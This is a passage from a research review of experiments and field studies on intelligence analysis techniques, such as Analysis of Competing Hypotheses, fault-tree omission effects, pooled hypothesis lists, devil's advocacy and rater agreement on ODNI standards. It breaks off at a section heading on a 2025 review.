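The researchers also tried improving the analysts' answers after they were handed in. They first recalibrated each set of four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, changing the figures as little as possible. If an analyst gives the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so the correction takes 5 points from each and leaves 15, 25, 35 and 25. Across all fifty analysts, this cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total is simpler and did slightly better, with an error of 13. Recalibration almost eliminated the gap between the ACH users and the others.

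Then they averaged across analysts. With all fifty combined, the error fell to 9 points, 61 per cent below the starting figure. Most of the improvement came with the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help.

These are big gains for very little work, but recalibrating random numbers also reduced their error, from 33 points to 21, because totals far above 100 per cent are a large source of error. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have had an error of 13.5, about the same as the typical analyst after the simpler correction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population and ignoring the captive would have given an error of 9.5, nearly as good as fifty analysts together.

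The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that averaging recovers real knowledge. As the researchers averaged more analysts' judgments, the combined ranking came closer to the correct one. Averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking. Individual analysts had apparently picked up a little information about which tribes were more likely, and averaging cancelled some of the random error in their judgments.

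Evidence from outside the experiment offers some support. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and they could remove much of this bias by making the forecasts more extreme. American agencies have also run a classified prediction market, in which analysts estimate the probability of events and see the pooled estimate. Forecasts from the market were substantially more accurate than those analysts made in the usual way on the same questions.

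Neither correction supplies a missing hypothesis, and recalibration can hide that one is missing. In the example of the brigades on the border, an analyst who suspects another explanation but can't name it might give an exercise 15 per cent, a coercive signal 22 and an attack 20. Those figures total 57, so software that divides each by the total will report 26, 39 and 35, which no longer show that the analyst doubted the list. Asking before recalibration whether a low total reflects an arithmetic error or doubt would prevent this.

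Averaging analysts' probabilities works poorly when they list different hypotheses. If one of three analysts gives a crackdown at home 43 per cent and the other two don't list it, counting the omissions as zero reduces the average to 14 per cent. It would be better to show all three the combined list and ask them again.

### Rougher evidence and other participants

Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes uncertainty with words such as "likely" and the letter-and-number codes that NATO uses to grade sources. The 227 participants, Canadian graduates recruited online, had to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants, who did not always agree. One group used an online version of ACH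 modelled on the standard software, and the other used no set technique.

Beforehand, participants had said what probability they attached to each word and code. Karvetski and Mandel used those probabilities to calculate what each person should have concluded. ACH made no significant difference to how close people came to that answer. In both groups, the probabilities participants gave the two possibilities added up to more than 100 per cent on average. Both groups were also too cautious. Bayes' theorem put the average answer 33 points away from even odds, but participants moved only 13.

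The six cases formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions within each pair, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users missed this standard by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant's claim that they thought was as likely to be false as true still had about a third of the effect on their matrix scores that a certain claim would have had. These measures test whether a person's judgements are consistent with each other, which is necessary for good analysis but does not guarantee a true conclusion.

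Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin ran another experiment that year, in which mock analysts judged probabilities before and after using ACH. The analysts' judgements became less coherent, according to Karvetski and Mandel, and group averages were less accurate after ACH. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, a form of double counting that an ACH matrix cannot prevent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

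A 2019 experiment tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw information. The groups were small, which weakens this null result. According to its power calculation, the experiment had a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium one. The possibility that a source was lying had the most effect on participants' judgements of credibility.

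In another ACH experiment, 191 law students read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect, some using ACH and some not. ACH was supposed to make them look harder for evidence of innocence, but both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

### Whether the matrix or the analyst is at fault

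In 2024 Dhami and colleagues published two studies of parts of the problem. In the first, they tested whether the layout of the matrix matters. They gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Some participants saw the usual ACH matrix, with hypotheses in columns, some saw the same matrix with hypotheses in rows, and some read the evidence as text. The researchers had chosen the marks so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would pick the wrong hypothesis.

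More than half of all participants picked it. Only those with the sideways matrix were significantly more likely to avoid it. They could read all the evidence on one hypothesis along a row before moving to the next. With Heuer's layout, participants have to combine the entries in each column at the end. One study with students is weak evidence for redesigning the matrix, but turning a table on its side takes almost no effort.

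In the second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked with the standard matrix but were not told to use ACH. About 66 per cent balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence. Of those who balanced both sides, 98 per cent changed their answer appropriately when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, the approach prescribed in ACH, did the same, but that group had only nine members.

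The researchers concluded that analysts are less prone to confirmation bias than the case for ACH assumes. This holds for combining the marks, but the participants didn't choose the marks themselves. In the Iowa experiment, the bias arose when people decided how strongly an item supported their favourite. An analyst could therefore assign marks unfairly and still combine them correctly.

Researchers from several universities, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, asked whether structured techniques fall short because they impose a fixed sequence of steps. They built TRACE, a technique that supports people's reasoning without making them follow a set order. They recruited American graduates through an online marketplace and compared TRACE with a typical step-by-step technique and with unaided reasoning. People using TRACE produced the best-reasoned answers.

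The team that tested TRACE had also designed it, although it registered its plans in advance, which protects against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. One of the control conditions was slightly flawed because, in 40 cases, respondents could add comments to the shared source document, an aid the design had not intended. The study measured the quality of reasoning against a written scheme, so an auditor cannot infer from a high score that the list of explanations was complete.

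### Why reviewers disagree about ACH

Researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports ACH. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, describes itself as a modest attempt to evaluate twelve core techniques. In a 2017 article on the same techniques, Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". A year later, the researchers who ran the tribes experiment called that conclusion unwarranted.

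The disagreement is partly due to timing. In 2017 only the small early studies were available, and the larger experiments that found no benefit came later. But the critics also read the early studies differently. In the Iowa experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without experience but didn't benefit former analysts. This suggests that ACH can reduce bias in some people, but gives little support for its use by intelligence analysts.

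The critics also judge the early work by standards it was not designed to meet. They want a control group that does not know ACH, enough participants for a reliable comparison, and a measure of whether the answers are right. Some people in the early control groups already knew ACH and may have used it. Nearly all the early researchers measured something other than the accuracy of participants' probability estimates.

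In a 2009 lecture to the US National Academies, Heuer himself objected to judging a technique by its accuracy. He argued that accuracy depends on what is known at the time, that circumstances change, and that a probability is hard to mark as right or wrong. He preferred to judge a technique by the quality of the analysis. His objection holds for a single forecast about one country. It doesn't apply to the tribes task, where the correct probabilities follow from the information provided, and it is weaker when an intelligence service can score hundreds of forecasts.

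So far, the sceptics have the better case about weighing evidence. The later experiments used different tasks and participants, and none found that ACH made conclusions more accurate or coherent. But several share authors, so it would help if teams that have not taken part in the debate repeated them.

### The reply from practice

Practitioners object that these experiments do not reflect how analysts work. A real assessment may take a team several weeks, with sources that contradict one another and colleagues who know different parts of the subject. Heuer thought analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) was especially useful for groups, partly because it makes their disagreements less personal. That benefit does not apply to a participant who spends a morning filling in a form alone.

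The sceptics answer that ACH should work better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, so failure on the tidy problem is a bad sign. This is only partly convincing, because ACH is meant to help people keep track of more evidence than they can hold in their heads, and twelve facts on one page need little tracking. ACH could fail there and still be useful on a case with four hundred reports. The Iowa experiment used 60 items, which is closer to such a case, but it was too small to settle the matter.

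There is little evidence on whether ACH helps teams. Convertino and colleagues (2008) studied nine groups of three students, all using a shared version of ACH. Dhami and colleagues report that confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group and was stronger where members began with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that teams using a shared matrix still need members who disagree.

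*Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* describes a more realistic test, in which groups of professional analysts drafted reports together on an online platform using a new technique called Contending Analyses. The test compared these reports with ones the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. This design answers the complaint about artificial tasks, but a difference between the reports could come from the platform, the group work or the technique.

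The tidiness of the tasks matters most at ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses. In the tribes experiment, analysts only had to copy four names from the page, and 48 of the 50 did so. Unlike most ACH researchers, Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses that people came up with. Their participants were 27 junior engineers, who used ACH or one of two other techniques, neither designed mainly for testing hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues report that the ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than the others.

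## Experiments on finding missing hypotheses and on assigned dissent

Most of the ACH experiments gave people a complete list of explanations. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein instead gave people a list with some of its main entries missing and measured whether they allowed for what was missing. The list was about cars, but no other laboratory work puts people as close to the position of an auditor reading a finished assessment.

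### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks they cannot measure directly, such as a leak from buried nuclear waste. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned one that lacked three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

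Anyone who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The table shows how far people did so, using the full-tree estimates as the standard.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
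| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, "other" should have grown sixfold, but it did not quite double. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. A second study found the same effect, and also found that people shown a pruned tree thought starting failures were less likely overall. If that carries over to warning papers, a short list of ways a crisis could begin may make the crisis seem unlikely.

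The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, although on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16 per cent for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, split between the two trees. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still did not adjust fully.

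The "correct" figures come from other participants, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups disagreed, but not why, or whether the full tree led people to give its named branches too large a share. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the disagreement in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure where one category ends and count an ignition fault under the battery, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. An auditor has most reason to worry about misplaced trust, because a fluent draft with tidy headings gives readers no reason to suspect that its author forgot anything.

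The participants also had help that most readers of an assessment lack, because their page included a line marked "all other problems" for them to fill in. The paper on the border troops listed a 70 per cent chance of an exercise and a 30 per cent chance of an invasion, with no line for other possibilities.

### How incomplete people's own lists are

Analysts have to come up with hypotheses as well as judge them. Between 1977 and 1980, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma ran a series of experiments, funded by the US Navy, on how people come up with hypotheses. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarizes them.

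In their most useful task, participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records from their own university to calculate the probability that a given list contained the true major, a direct measure of completeness that hardly anyone else has had. In one study, they told participants to leave out any subject with less than a 2 per cent chance of being the major. A perfect list under that rule would have contained the true major 89 per cent of the time. Senior students' lists contained it 48 per cent of the time, and lists from the university's professional course advisers contained it 51 per cent of the time.

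Thomas Mehle, a member of the group, gave mechanics and students written descriptions of faulty cars for his dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*. On average, the mechanics and the students each listed about 3.4 possible causes per problem. When Mehle combined everyone's lists and removed the illogical entries, nearly 18 causes remained. He had no way to compare the quality of the causes, so the mechanics' may have been better chosen. Both mechanics and students were overconfident about how complete their lists were. If all their estimates had been right, the causes on the combined list would have had a total probability of about 5, but a total probability can't exceed 1.

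Gettys and colleagues trace both failings to memory. To judge whether a list is complete, people have to think of what is missing from it, and if they could do that easily, they would have listed those items already. Two findings support this explanation. Overconfidence fell when participants had to write down some of the possibilities in the "all others" category, or when a computer showed them examples. People were also more overconfident about their own lists than about lists the experimenters gave them. The researchers suggest that people who made their own lists had already used up the alternatives they could recall. On this evidence, analysts are poor judges of whether their own lists are complete, and asking them for a confidence rating will not help much.

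In an earlier experiment, Gettys and Fisher studied when people look for more hypotheses. People mostly did so when new evidence contradicted the hypotheses they already had, and they added a new one only if it could compete with the leading one. In the worked case, nothing contradicted the "attack" hypothesis, so the crackdown on the miners went unnoticed.

People also seem to search memory with only part of the evidence. The Oklahoma group estimated that a hypothesis comes to mind when two or three of the available facts suggest it, and that people then check it quickly against the rest. An analyst thinking about brigades and ammunition will recall wars and exercises, but one who starts from the ammunition and the strike will easily think of a crackdown. Analysts might therefore find missing hypotheses by taking the facts in small, varied combinations and asking what each combination brings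 to mind, an easy exercise that the group did not test in this form.

### Support theory and the cost of a longer list

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of results like these. People, they proposed, attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

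P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description into its parts usually raises its support. Suppose an exercise has support of 6 and "something else" has 4. An analyst will put the probability of an exercise at 60 per cent. A colleague then replaces "something else" with a coercive signal, an attack and a crackdown, with support of 3, 2 and 2. The alternatives now total 7, so the probability of an exercise drops to 6 ÷ 13, or 46 per cent, even though no new reports have arrived.

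Doctors behave much as the theory predicts. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, and they gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent on the short list. The short list had led doctors to overlook appendicitis, or at least to give it too little weight, even though pain in the lower right abdomen is a classic sign of it.

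A longer list has a drawback too, which appeared in another of their tests. In it, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did, although the patient was the same. A list of five possible threats could likewise lead a minister to mobilise even though none of them had become more likely.

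The more detailed figure is also not always closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues asked four groups of physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each group estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from death in hospital to surviving more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164 per cent, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature, so naming an outcome had inflated its estimate every time. When medical students in Toronto judged only survival or death in hospital, the two figures added up to 99 per cent. The British analysts who judged the captive's tribe showed the same pattern.

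So an auditor who adds hypotheses to correct one error risks introducing another. The best protection available seems to be comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues recommend. Setting four detailed paragraphs on a coup beside one line on an exercise would bias the comparison toward the coup before anyone had weighed the evidence.

Later work has complicated the theory. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect, while listing unusual ones lowered its judged probability. In an example from *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, people think death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" is less likely than death from "a disease", although the two mean the same. Sloman and colleagues tested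 the explanation that people take a category to mean its typical members, so unusual examples draw their attention to weak cases. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to the effort of reading a more complicated description.

These results concern examples listed within one description that gets a single probability, whereas the doctors with the long list gave each diagnosis its own probability. In an assessment, writing "other explanations, such as a rehearsal for a parade or an unannounced visit by the president" may make readers take the whole category less seriously. Giving each explanation a separate line and its own estimate will probably make readers take them more seriously.

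It is less clear how much this matters among experienced people doing their own job. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) studied planners who organise searches for lost people. They divide a search area into segments, give each a probability of containing the person, and keep some probability for the "rest of the world", which is everywhere outside the area. According to Hill, long delays in finding somebody most often happen because the person had left the area and the planners widened the search too late. The US Coast Guard calls a similar fixation in searches at sea "scenario lock".

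Hill gave 32 experienced planners a map and asked them to estimate the chance that a missing deer hunter had left the search area. Those who considered five routes by which he could have left raised their estimate from 19 per cent to 22. Those who considered five segments inside the area lowered theirs from 16 per cent to 14. The difference was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 shifted in the predicted direction. Even so, small differences like this persist as the search goes on. If searchers have an even chance of finding the hunter when he is in the area, one fruitless search should raise an estimate of 14 per cent to 25 and an estimate of 22 per cent to 36, so the planner who started with the lower estimate will take longer to look elsewhere.

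### Pooling separate lists

The Oklahoma group's best and simplest remedy was to merge lists that people had made separately. On the student-majors task, a list made by one person had a 34 per cent chance of containing the true answer. The chance was 43 per cent for groups of four who discussed the task and 54 per cent for the merged lists of four people who had worked alone. The discussion groups did about as well as the merged lists of 1.8 people. Merged lists usually kept improving until they combined the work of 15 to 20 people.

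Other psychologists had seen the same loss in brainstorming groups. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of it to the need to take turns. While one person talks, the others forget ideas or stop producing them. People working alone showed a similar loss when the experimenters made them wait for a signal before speaking. Coulthart's systematic review in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found that meeting face to face reduces creativity, as did his small experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence. These findings count against structured brainstorming as the CIA manual describes it, and against Heuer's advice to begin ACH with a group discussion. A small change would address this in both cases, with analysts writing their lists alone first and meeting afterwards to sort them.

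The gain depends on the lists being different. Four analysts who trained together and read the same reporting will add less to one another's lists than four strangers would, but the experiment on majors can't be used to estimate how much less.

Gettys and colleagues also built a computer aid from pooled lists. They asked people to list possible majors for one course at a time, stored the answers, and had the computer suggest any major that people had listed for several of a student's courses. The suggestions raised the students' lists from 48 to 57 per cent and the advisers' from 51 to 60 per cent, because people recognised good candidates they had failed to recall. The participants' own additions beyond the aid's suggestions had a combined probability of under 1 per cent, so the aid's list alone would have done about as well as the person using it. But college majors are a closed set, and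 someone had already collected the associations, while no intelligence service has a comparable store for coups.

### Asking for another explanation

An auditor usually reads the draft before thinking about the problem, and this can influence which alternatives the auditor thinks of. In one Oklahoma experiment, participants had to guess what an unknown "area X" was. They were told that people spent little time there, that it smelled unusual, and that it was open only in business hours. Participants who were first given the suggestion "bakery" tended to propose restaurants and flower shops, while those given "dump" proposed sewage works and chemical plants. A suggestion changed people's answers a lot when it pointed to a reading of the facts they were less likely to reach unprompted, but hardly at all when it fitted the more obvious reading.

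Asking participants for a hypothesis that fitted the facts "for another reason" almost eliminated the bias among those who found one. The task required them to reinterpret the facts rather than just name a second shop.

Psychologists have tested several instructions of this kind. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little, but the bias largely disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way had it reached the opposite result. This "consider the opposite" instruction helps people weigh evidence between two known positions. It would help an analyst who dismisses a field hospital as a training prop, but the alternative it prompts the analyst to consider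 is only "not an exercise", which is no more specific than a hypothesis labelled "other".

In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, made people less biased, apparently because it led them to think of further alternatives. Explaining an implausible alternative did not have this effect. If the result holds for intelligence work, a reviewer who raises one credible rival explanation may also think of others that the assessment omitted.

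Requiring people to come up with many hypotheses can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, seemingly because they found the task hard and took that as a sign that there were few alternatives. Requiring every paper to consider ten hypotheses might similarly make its writers more confident in the one they started with.

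### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan or judgement has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, popularised the technique. For the border paper, the team leader might say, "It is spring, and we were wrong about the brigades. What were they there for?" With this wording, colleagues are free to voice doubts, and they have to explain specifically how the paper went wrong. That explanation must name a cause, so the premortem seems better suited to finding omitted hypotheses than a general call for criticism.

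The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for outcomes, citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That paper found that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an event they treated as certain. But looking back from an imagined future made no difference by itself, and the researchers counted and classified the reasons without checking whether any were correct. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students review a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps people who are overconfident, but intelligence analysts making strategic forecasts tended not to be. Neither study measured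 whether a premortem helps people find the true explanation when it is missing from their list.

### Assigned dissent

The other common remedy is to assign someone to disagree. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three procedures using small groups of MBA students asked to recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups discussed the case until they reached consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a recommendation and its assumptions, and the other half criticised it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half instead built a rival recommendation on opposing assumptions. The two halves of each devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry group then had to agree on a recommendation.

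Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, which matters here because unexamined assumptions keep hypothesis lists short. The consensus groups were happier with their decision and more eager to keep working together.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory research found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than a single expert's recommendation did. The evidence that dialectical inquiry also did so was weaker. Coulthart, too, counts devil's advocacy among the techniques with moderate to strong support. His review found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but his own experiment did not confirm this.

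Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought these studies had used the wrong comparison. In two papers in 2001, she and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view. In one, sincere dissenters led the rest of the group to more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. This was true even when the advocate believed the position, as long as the others knew the experimenters had assigned the role. In the other, people who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

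Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter makes the others wonder what they have missed, because a sensible colleague has seen the same facts and still disagrees, at some social risk. They don't have to make that effort with a devil's advocate. They know the speech will persuade nobody, so they can spend the time rehearsing replies, and afterwards they may feel that they have given the other side a hearing.

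Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar difference in 2002, with 201 employees and managers as participants. Groups of three whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look for information that favoured the group's preferred choice, and devil's advocacy reduced this tendency less. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, with the facts divided so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never found the best candidate. Groups that began with different favourites succeeded more often, even when all the favourites were wrong.

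These results are largely compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Schweiger and Schwenk compared assigned dissent with little or no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent, so devil's advocacy can be better than consensus and worse than sincere disagreement. The procedures also differed. Schweiger's students had to write down their assumptions and settle on a recommendation that the critics would accept, whereas Nemeth's could listen to the advocate and then continue as before. An advocate is likely to do more good if the authors must respond in the text than if the advocate only speaks for ten minutes at the end of a meeting.

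Very little of this research measures omissions. In the job-candidate study, groups knew all four candidates from the start. Even in the strategy studies, judges scored the quality of what groups wrote, without a list of what they had left out. A devil's advocate can argue well and still miss the hypothesis that matters. If the team thinks the brigades are on exercise, an able advocate would argue that they are preparing to invade, and the team might discuss only those two possibilities without anyone mentioning the miners. In dialectical inquiry, critics must also build a rival account, but that account may be wrong too.

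Managers cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but they can make sincere disagreement more likely by having two or three reviewers write down their own explanations of the evidence before they see the draft. Any reviewer whose list differs from the draft's then has a real disagreement with it, formed before seeing its hypotheses.

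## What reviews of finished intelligence reports show

Most participants in these experiments worked on invented problems, in conditions unlike those most intelligence analysts work in. Reviews of finished reports examine real work, but the reviewers have no control group and usually no correct answer to compare the reports with.

### RAND's pilot review

The pilot review by Artner and colleagues is the closest thing to a field test of structured techniques. They checked 63 US intelligence products for signs that the analysts had used one.

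The review covered 63 intelligence products. Of these, 29 were CIA intelligence assessments, the agency's longest form of current intelligence, which it posted on an internal site during two weeks in July 2014. The review used CIA papers because the agency puts particular weight on structured techniques, and long papers because many analysts find the techniques too slow for short ones. Another 14 were products that the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole, posted the same month, excluding memos under five pages. The other 20 were a random sample of 2013 CIA and DIA papers on four selected issues.

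| Products | Number | Used a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| NIC products, July 2014 | 14 | 2 | Scenarios, "what if?" analysis |
| CIA and DIA papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |
| Total | 63 | 16 | |

Two more NIC products had a box on scenarios or an appendix of indicators. The reviewers counted an appendix of indicators as use of a technique in the 2013 sample, so 18 may be a fairer total than 16. With either total, about seven in ten papers showed no technique, even though the sample leaned towards places where techniques should be common.

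None of the 63 openly used ACH, the technique researchers have tested most. Analysts may have used it, or another technique, without saying so. Artner and colleagues thought this was unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them had a note explaining the research methods.

The reviewers thought the techniques helped. Papers that used them covered a wider range of outcomes and did clearly better on the standard for alternatives. They were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at logical argument. Most of the CIA papers that didn't use a technique gave the consensus view without stating its assumptions and predicted that current trends would continue. Artner and colleagues write that they saw no alternative hypotheses in any paper without a technique. This seems inconsistent with their own account of the NIC products, a few of which briefly discussed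 alternative outcomes without using a technique.

Some papers built on a technique also left out something important. One CIA paper examined how several scenarios would affect the stability of a key country. It discussed how much difficulty each would cause the government, but not what might bring the government down. Other scenario papers didn't explain where their scenarios came from, or gave indicators too general to observe.

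### Why the review cannot show cause

Analysts decided for themselves when to use a technique. They are more likely to think of scenarios when writing about a country's next ten years than when estimating a missile's range, and the first paper would cover more outcomes even without the technique because of its subject. Keener analysts, or offices with more time, may also be more likely to use techniques and might have written broader papers anyway.

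The measure of quality also favoured the techniques. A paper built on four scenarios will always contain four outcomes, so its breadth is weak evidence that the technique improved anyone's thinking. The reviewers did not check whether any of the papers proved right, so a paper could have scored well for breadth even if all four of its scenarios were wrong.

Every paper that used a technique dealt mainly with how events might develop, rather than a factual question about the present or past. The review therefore offers little guidance on questions such as why two brigades have already moved to a border.

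Artner and colleagues present the review as a demonstration of a method and warn against generalising from it. They also describe a better test, in which reviewers would pick a factual question that analysts had to answer without good evidence and that reliable reporting later settled, such as the properties of a secret weapon. The reviewers would then check whether a technique had led anyone to suggest the correct answer. Such a study would measure omitted hypotheses directly. If managers also assigned the technique at random, the study could show whether the technique caused any improvement.

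### How often analysts use the techniques, and why

There are few firm figures on how often analysts use structured techniques. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods in 2014 and held a focus group with analysts. They found that none of the agencies involved routinely measured this. ODNI and the agencies did grade samples of finished papers, but they did not examine the techniques used to produce them.

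In interviews, almost everyone mentioned that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming, especially when a paper is due quickly. Advocates replied that using one early can save time later, when colleagues edit the draft and negotiate over its wording. Some regional offices reportedly used techniques widely and with good results, particularly on hard issues for senior readers. If other offices follow the same pattern, analysts are using the techniques mostly on papers that already get more time and attention, which makes the techniques' effect even harder to isolate.

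Artner and colleagues proposed surveying analysts across all the agencies about which techniques they use and why they avoid the others. RAND had recently completed a similar survey for a Marine Corps intelligence centre. Without this data, a service that requires its analysts to learn twelve techniques can't tell which ones they stop using after training.

### Whether raters agree about the standards

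ODNI's reviewers use a scoring guide to grade papers against Directive 203. The guide describes poor, fair, good and excellent work on nearly every standard. Thomas Fingar, ODNI's first head of analysis, said that data on thousands of products showed analysis was improving. That conclusion depends on whether different reviewers give the same paper similar grades.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports what it describes as the first empirical test. In it, 41 postgraduate students in London used a slightly simplified version of the guide to grade 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students grading each report. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when differences between scores mostly reflect who did the scoring and near 1 when they mostly reflect the reports. Without training, the students'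 agreement was 0.29.

In a second experiment, 36 new students first spent up to 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on how to grade a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61 on the ten reports that had three raters, but with so few reports, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from below zero to 0.89. The training probably explains only part of the rise. Marcoci and colleagues had picked the reports that caused the most disagreement in the first experiment, and extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time. Students who had practised together also graded the same report, so they may have shared their group's reading of the guide rather than a common standard.

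A larger experiment, published in 2019, produced more stable figures. Fifteen people with experience marking essays trained together for two hours and then graded the same 64 reports over four days.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By the usual benchmarks, agreement below 0.40 is poor and agreement of 0.60 or above is good, so a service should not rely on one reviewer's grade. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the agreement figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. The raters were novices and the problems were self-contained, so it is unclear whether experienced reviewers would agree more or less about real papers.

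The raters' comments are more worrying for anyone looking for framing errors. One recalled a report that scored very well without addressing its assigned question. Others complained that the guide rewarded headings and visible labels more than reasoning, and that an author who explained a probability badly could lose more marks than one who didn't explain it at all. An AI analyst can easily produce headings and labels without having considered the right explanations.

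Agreement among reviewers also doesn't show that a report is complete, since three reviewers could all grade the border paper's alternatives as good without any of them thinking of the coup. A National Intelligence University (2024) paper reports that supporters of the standards and many of the standards' critics accept that they improved on what came before. The paper calls using the standards necessary but insufficient for good analysis.

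### The 2025 review of the Russia assessment

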